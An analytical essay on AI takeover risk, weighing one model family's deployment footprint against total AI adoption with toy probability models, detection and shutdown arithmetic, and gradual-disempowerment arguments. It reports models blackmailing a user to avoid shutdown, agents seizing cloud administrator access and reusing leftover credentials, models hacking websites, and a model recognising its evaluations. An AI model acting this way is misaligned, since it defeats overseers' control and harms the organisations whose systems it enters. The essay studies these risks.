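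Anthropic has some evidence that coherent goals are hard to produce by accident. When its researchers tried to train misaligned models, small changes to normal training didn't readily give a model a consistent hidden goal. One of these models misbehaved only in some settings, which looked more like a general tendency to misbehave than a plan. Most of these experiments used models weaker than Opus 4.6, so they are weaker evidence about the strongest models.

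In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much safer than consistent misalignment. He points out that a model might misbehave when it has enough leverage to gain a lot. In that case, the 1% of tasks in which Family A misbehaved would be the ones that mattered most, and many copies might gain that leverage at the same time.

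Copies may not need to communicate to act alike, since similar situations will often lead them to similar choices. They can also affect one another through the systems they work in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an internal test in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud. In a separate test the same day, another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new access for itself. This shows that separate runs can build on each other's work without a shared memory. It is not evidence of a plan between them, since OpenAI attributes its models' actions to attempts to complete cybersecurity tests. A rival's model could presumably have used the same leftover material.

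These cases also show why the argument's conclusion is too strong. A family's footprint is a reasonable first estimate of the access a misaligned system starts with, but a capable system may gain more, as OpenAI's agents did. The footprint can also overstate one system's access, because the family may include several releases with different goals, or copies whose goals conflict.

### A toy model of one family and ten

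A calculation shows how the number of model families could affect the risk. Suppose AI does 60% of all work, and serious harm happens if misaligned models do at least 40% of all work. In one economy, a single family does the whole 60%, while in another, ten families do 6% each. Each family has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and if one is misaligned, all its copies are too.

The expected misaligned share is the same in both economies:

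one family: 0.1 × 60% = 6%

ten families: 10 × 0.1 × 6% = 6%

The chance of serious harm is very different. With one family it is simply the chance that the family is misaligned, 0.1. With ten, at least seven have to be misaligned, because six families do only 36% of the work. If they fail independently, the chance is

sum over k = 7 to 10 of C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k) ≈ 0.000009

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k families out of ten. That is about 1 in 110,000. The price of this safety is that small problems become much more common. The chance that at least one family is misaligned rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. As with the insurer whose customers used different models, the average stays the same while the worst outcome becomes much rarer.

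The weakest assumption here is that different developers' alignment failures are independent. Developers learn from each other's research and may use similar methods to keep their models aligned. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that defence in depth, which protects one system with several safety techniques in case some fail, depends on how far those techniques fail under the same conditions. The same reasoning applies to ten developers who all rely on similar techniques. In experiments by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models from across the AI industry, including Claude, misbehaved in similar ways, for example by blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. This suggests a common cause, which could lie in the models' training or in the test scenarios.

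Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one common cause misaligns all ten families. To keep each family's total chance at 10%, its chance q of failing when the common cause is absent has to satisfy

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.1, so q ≈ 0.053

The chance that at least seven families are misaligned is then almost exactly 0.05, because the common cause accounts for nearly all of it. That is half the risk of the single-family economy but more than 5,000 times the risk with ten independent families. Most of the benefit of having ten suppliers disappears, even though each is as safe as before.

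The amount of work that misaligned models need in order to cause harm matters just as much. The table shows the chance of harm for different values of this threshold.

| Harm needs at least | One family | Ten independent families | Ten families with a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all work | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 10% of all work | 10% | 26% | 14% |
| 15% of all work | 10% | 7% | 6% |
| 40% of all work | 10% | 0.0009% | 5% |

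If doing 12% of the work or less is enough for misaligned models to cause harm, ten model families are more dangerous than one, because there are more chances for something to go wrong. Ten are safer only if harm requires a larger share. Low thresholds are the ones that matter at present. By the rough middle estimate from four sectors, Claude does about 7% of all work and AI as a whole about 15%, so no combination of today's models could reach a threshold of 40%.

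Both total adoption and the division of work among families matter in this model. Total adoption limits the share of work that misaligned models can do. If AI did only 30% of the work, misaligned models couldn't do 40%, however the work was divided. The division among families affects how likely the misaligned share is to get near that limit.

The calculation also adds up the work of every misaligned family, which assumes that they would act together. They might not, because a common cause could give ten families ten different unintended goals. If they never acted together, no misaligned system in the second economy would hold more than 6%. If there were a 50% chance that they acted together after such a failure, the risk of one group holding at least 40% would fall from 5% to 2.5%. The actual chance can't be derived from this calculation, and the 10% and 5% are invented too, so the results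 show which facts would change the answer but don't measure how large the danger is.

### Detection, shutdown and replacement

A large footprint also exposes a family to more scrutiny. If people have an independent chance d of catching each attempt at misbehaviour, the chance that they catch at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If d, the chance of detecting each attempt, is only 1%, the chance of catching at least one is about 10% over ten attempts and about 95% over 300. Anthropic makes a similar argument about sabotage of its own research. It expects that catching even a small share of attempts would probably be enough, because it would then look for the others. It has much less ability to monitor its models at other organisations, but thinks those organisations would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable actions.

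This protection depends on the model making attempts before it can do serious damage. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems that seek influence first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Widespread use could then produce thousands of days of good behaviour and no early attempts to catch.

Developers may also fail to notice problems. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. Good test results can also be hard to interpret. Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised evaluations so often that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, no longer considered low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence either way.

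The developer's power to switch a model off is a stronger reply to the argument from footprint. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 worldwide within hours, and in the economy with one family, a single decision could stop every misaligned copy. With ten families, several developers might have to act, and each would first need to know that its own model was affected. But a shutdown would be much more disruptive in the first economy, where switching off one family would stop 60% of all work. In the second, it would stop only 6%, and the nine other families could take over some of that. The developer also can't switch off copies it can't reach, such as open models or those on a classified network.

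In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) accepts that the possibility of a shutdown would make things harder for AIs that opposed people, but he doubts that it would stop a very large population of them. He expects them to find a way to obtain computers that people couldn't turn off. He calls his account of how this might happen speculative. It also assumes that the AIs already want to work together, so it can't show that they would.

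New versions limit how long any one set of weights stays in use. Anthropic warns that alignment depends so much on the details of fine-tuning that its conclusions about Opus 4.6 don't automatically apply to later models. The next release could therefore remove an unintended goal or introduce a new one. If each release had an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one of five would be is 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%. Each release would normally take over its predecessor's permissions, so a misaligned one would start with the family's existing footprint.

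A misaligned version might also try to pass its goal on by influencing how the developer trains its successor. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Opus 4.6 because the model showed almost no tendency to do it, and it would have to alter so much training data that the changes would be hard to hide.

### The case for total adoption

Christiano's scenario could happen without one dominant model family. He argues that as organisations automate more of their work, they come to depend on systems that pursue easily measured stand-ins for what people want. For example, a police force that aims to reduce complaints could do so by suppressing them. Some systems may also come to seek influence for its own sake. Eventually society could reach a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

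Christiano describes a chain of failures in which a war, natural disaster or cyberattack pushes a few automated systems into conditions they weren't trained for, and they stop working as intended. This makes the disturbance larger, so more systems fail. Influence-seeking systems also stop cooperating, because their influence now depends more on who has control afterwards than on keeping their current roles. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without first making a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines.

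On this account, the danger depends on whether people could still do the work. The systems need not come from the same developer or agree on a plan. The bank whose staff no longer know how to repair its payment routine is in trouble whichever model fails, and a contract with a second supplier is of little use if both models fail under the same conditions. Total adoption is a better guide to this danger than footprint, but an imperfect one, because an organisation can use a lot of AI and still keep enough trained staff to manage without it.

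In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said the end of this process would be hard to reverse. Once people have handed their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could also stop them from taking it back. In his 2019 discussion, his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. His scenario doesn't require Wei Dai's single-AI economy, which he treated as one of many factors that could make it worse.

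Karnofsky makes the most direct case for counting all AIs. He argues that if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate with each other, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." In that case, he says, it would not help that many companies and governments have AI and no single system could overpower the rest.

Karnofsky's numbers support the argument for total adoption less than that sentence suggests. He estimates that the developer of a single human-level system could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. All the copies would be the same model, run by one developer, which is the situation in the argument from footprint. He adds that if people created few AIs, the situation might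 be even more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI could make many copies of itself and have little competition for computers, so low adoption is not automatically safe in his account.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further and describe a risk that doesn't require a misaligned system. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. For more than a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People can buy what they want mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, workers by default stop receiving the money, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

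Something similar could happen in government. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, and that reason weakens if the revenue comes from AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes like these to reinforce each other, since companies that gain from replacing people can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. The economy could grow quickly throughout, so people might get richer while losing their ability to decide what purposes it serves.

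This scenario could occur even if every model did exactly what its developer and customer asked, so the probability of misalignment in the toy model could be zero. It would also make no difference whether one model family or ten did the work. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies routes to disaster, also attributes gradual loss of control to the deep integration of many AIs into society rather than to any single agent.

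This is a strong argument that total adoption matters, but footprint bears on a slightly different question, which is how much power one misaligned system could take. People could lose control of their institutions without any system gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because the power would be spread across markets and organisations that nobody directed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while people still did most of the work, institutions would continue to need them.

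### Would rival families cooperate?

Dividing work among suppliers protects people much less if misaligned models from different families would help each other. Karnofsky assumes they would be willing to coordinate and asks what would follow, but leaves open whether the assumption is true. Two such models might both gain from weaker human control, but each would also have reason to fear the other, because they might want different things and have no reliable way to enforce a bargain.

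One reader of Christiano's post argued that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to police each other. He compared them to national leaders: if every leader in the world launched a coup on the same day, societies might not recover, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that such failures can spread without any agreement. In China's Warlord Era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders seized power in the same period. Once the central authority was weak, each had a reason to act before the others did.

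The comparison with warlords suggests that rival families could be dangerous together even if they never cooperated, because one family's misbehaviour might create an opportunity for another. But warlords also fought each other, and conflict between misaligned systems could either give people time to respond or cause more damage. There is very little evidence on which is more likely.

Having several families would help most if some of them stayed aligned. Christiano expects that even if people fail to align AI fully, they will probably be able to build AIs that help defend them from other AIs. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman described a possible outcome in which AI systems have taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI remains under human control. In the toy model, the chance that at least one family is aligned is 90% with a single family, at least 95% with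 ten families and a common cause, and almost 100% with ten independent families. An aligned family with 6% of the work might not be strong enough to protect anyone, but a single-family economy would have no alternative if its one family failed.

### Capability, laboratories and key posts

Both measures would matter little if one system became far more capable than everything else, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff. In Karnofsky's summary, such a system might make better plans than people can imagine, quickly acquire great wealth and develop advanced weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company made it. On this view, spreading today's work among ten suppliers would make almost no difference.

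The disagreement is mainly about how large a lead can become before rivals catch up or people react. Christiano accepts that faster progress makes broad deployment less likely. In that case, he expects the same basic problems, but "within an AI lab rather than across the world". Footprint therefore matters most in slower scenarios, where no system is powerful enough to do without the access customers have given it.

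A model can have unusually valuable access inside its developer's laboratory before it has any customers. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, and used it for research, model training and security. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a newer model, which it used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but had not released to customers and did not plan to. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

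Internal access at the laboratory matters more than the same amount of access at a bank, where a misaligned system would affect only that bank. The laboratory makes the next model, so a misaligned system there could affect the code, data and safety research behind every later release, which customers would then install themselves.

OpenAI's experience shows that a model can do harm outside the laboratory that runs it. In 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, broke into systems at Hugging Face, and Axios reports that the internal model was the primary driver. A measure of customer use taken that day would not have included the internal model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it, which shows that a developer can act quickly once it knows about a problem. In its safety overview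 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation of such models, monitoring of everything they do, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it.

These incidents also changed how Anthropic rates its own models. In February it put the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". When it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said the change reflected greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests.

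Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest evidence of where a developer expects a misaligned model to be most dangerous. They list eight routes to catastrophe. Six involve Anthropic's own research and computers, one involves other AI developers, and one involves major governments. None involves banks, power grids or ordinary software firms. A 2025 pilot version of the report also focused on Anthropic and major governments, because the company believed its model was likely to have the most powerful access there (Anthropic, 2025).

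If Anthropic is right, most of the catastrophic risk from a model family comes from a few places, and the family's total share of the economy's work is a fairly poor guide to that risk. But the list may partly reflect what Anthropic can see, since it acknowledges that it knows less about how other organisations use its models. Mowshowitz also denies that ruling out eight routes rules out all others, and thinks the reports pay too little attention to harm that a model causes incidentally while pursuing another aim.

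Governments are the main exception to the focus on laboratories. Anthropic believes they account for a large majority of the risk that remains after AI developers. It worries that a model could influence what a government does by shaping the information that reaches important decision-makers. It considered this unlikely for Opus 4.6, because the model would have to mislead officials repeatedly without anyone noticing, and because governments tend to adopt new technology cautiously. It also rated monitoring as weak protection here, because Anthropic can see little of what happens in government systems.

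A few influential tasks can matter more than thousands of routine ones. Suppose ten of Family A's 200 daily tasks at the invented ministry are briefings for the minister. They make up 0.3% of the economy's work, and they count as supervised because a person reads each one. But a slanted briefing could change a law that also affects the bank and the grid operator. The minister could ask a second AI tool to check the briefing, but half of the ministry's AI work goes to Family A, so the second tool might well run the same model.
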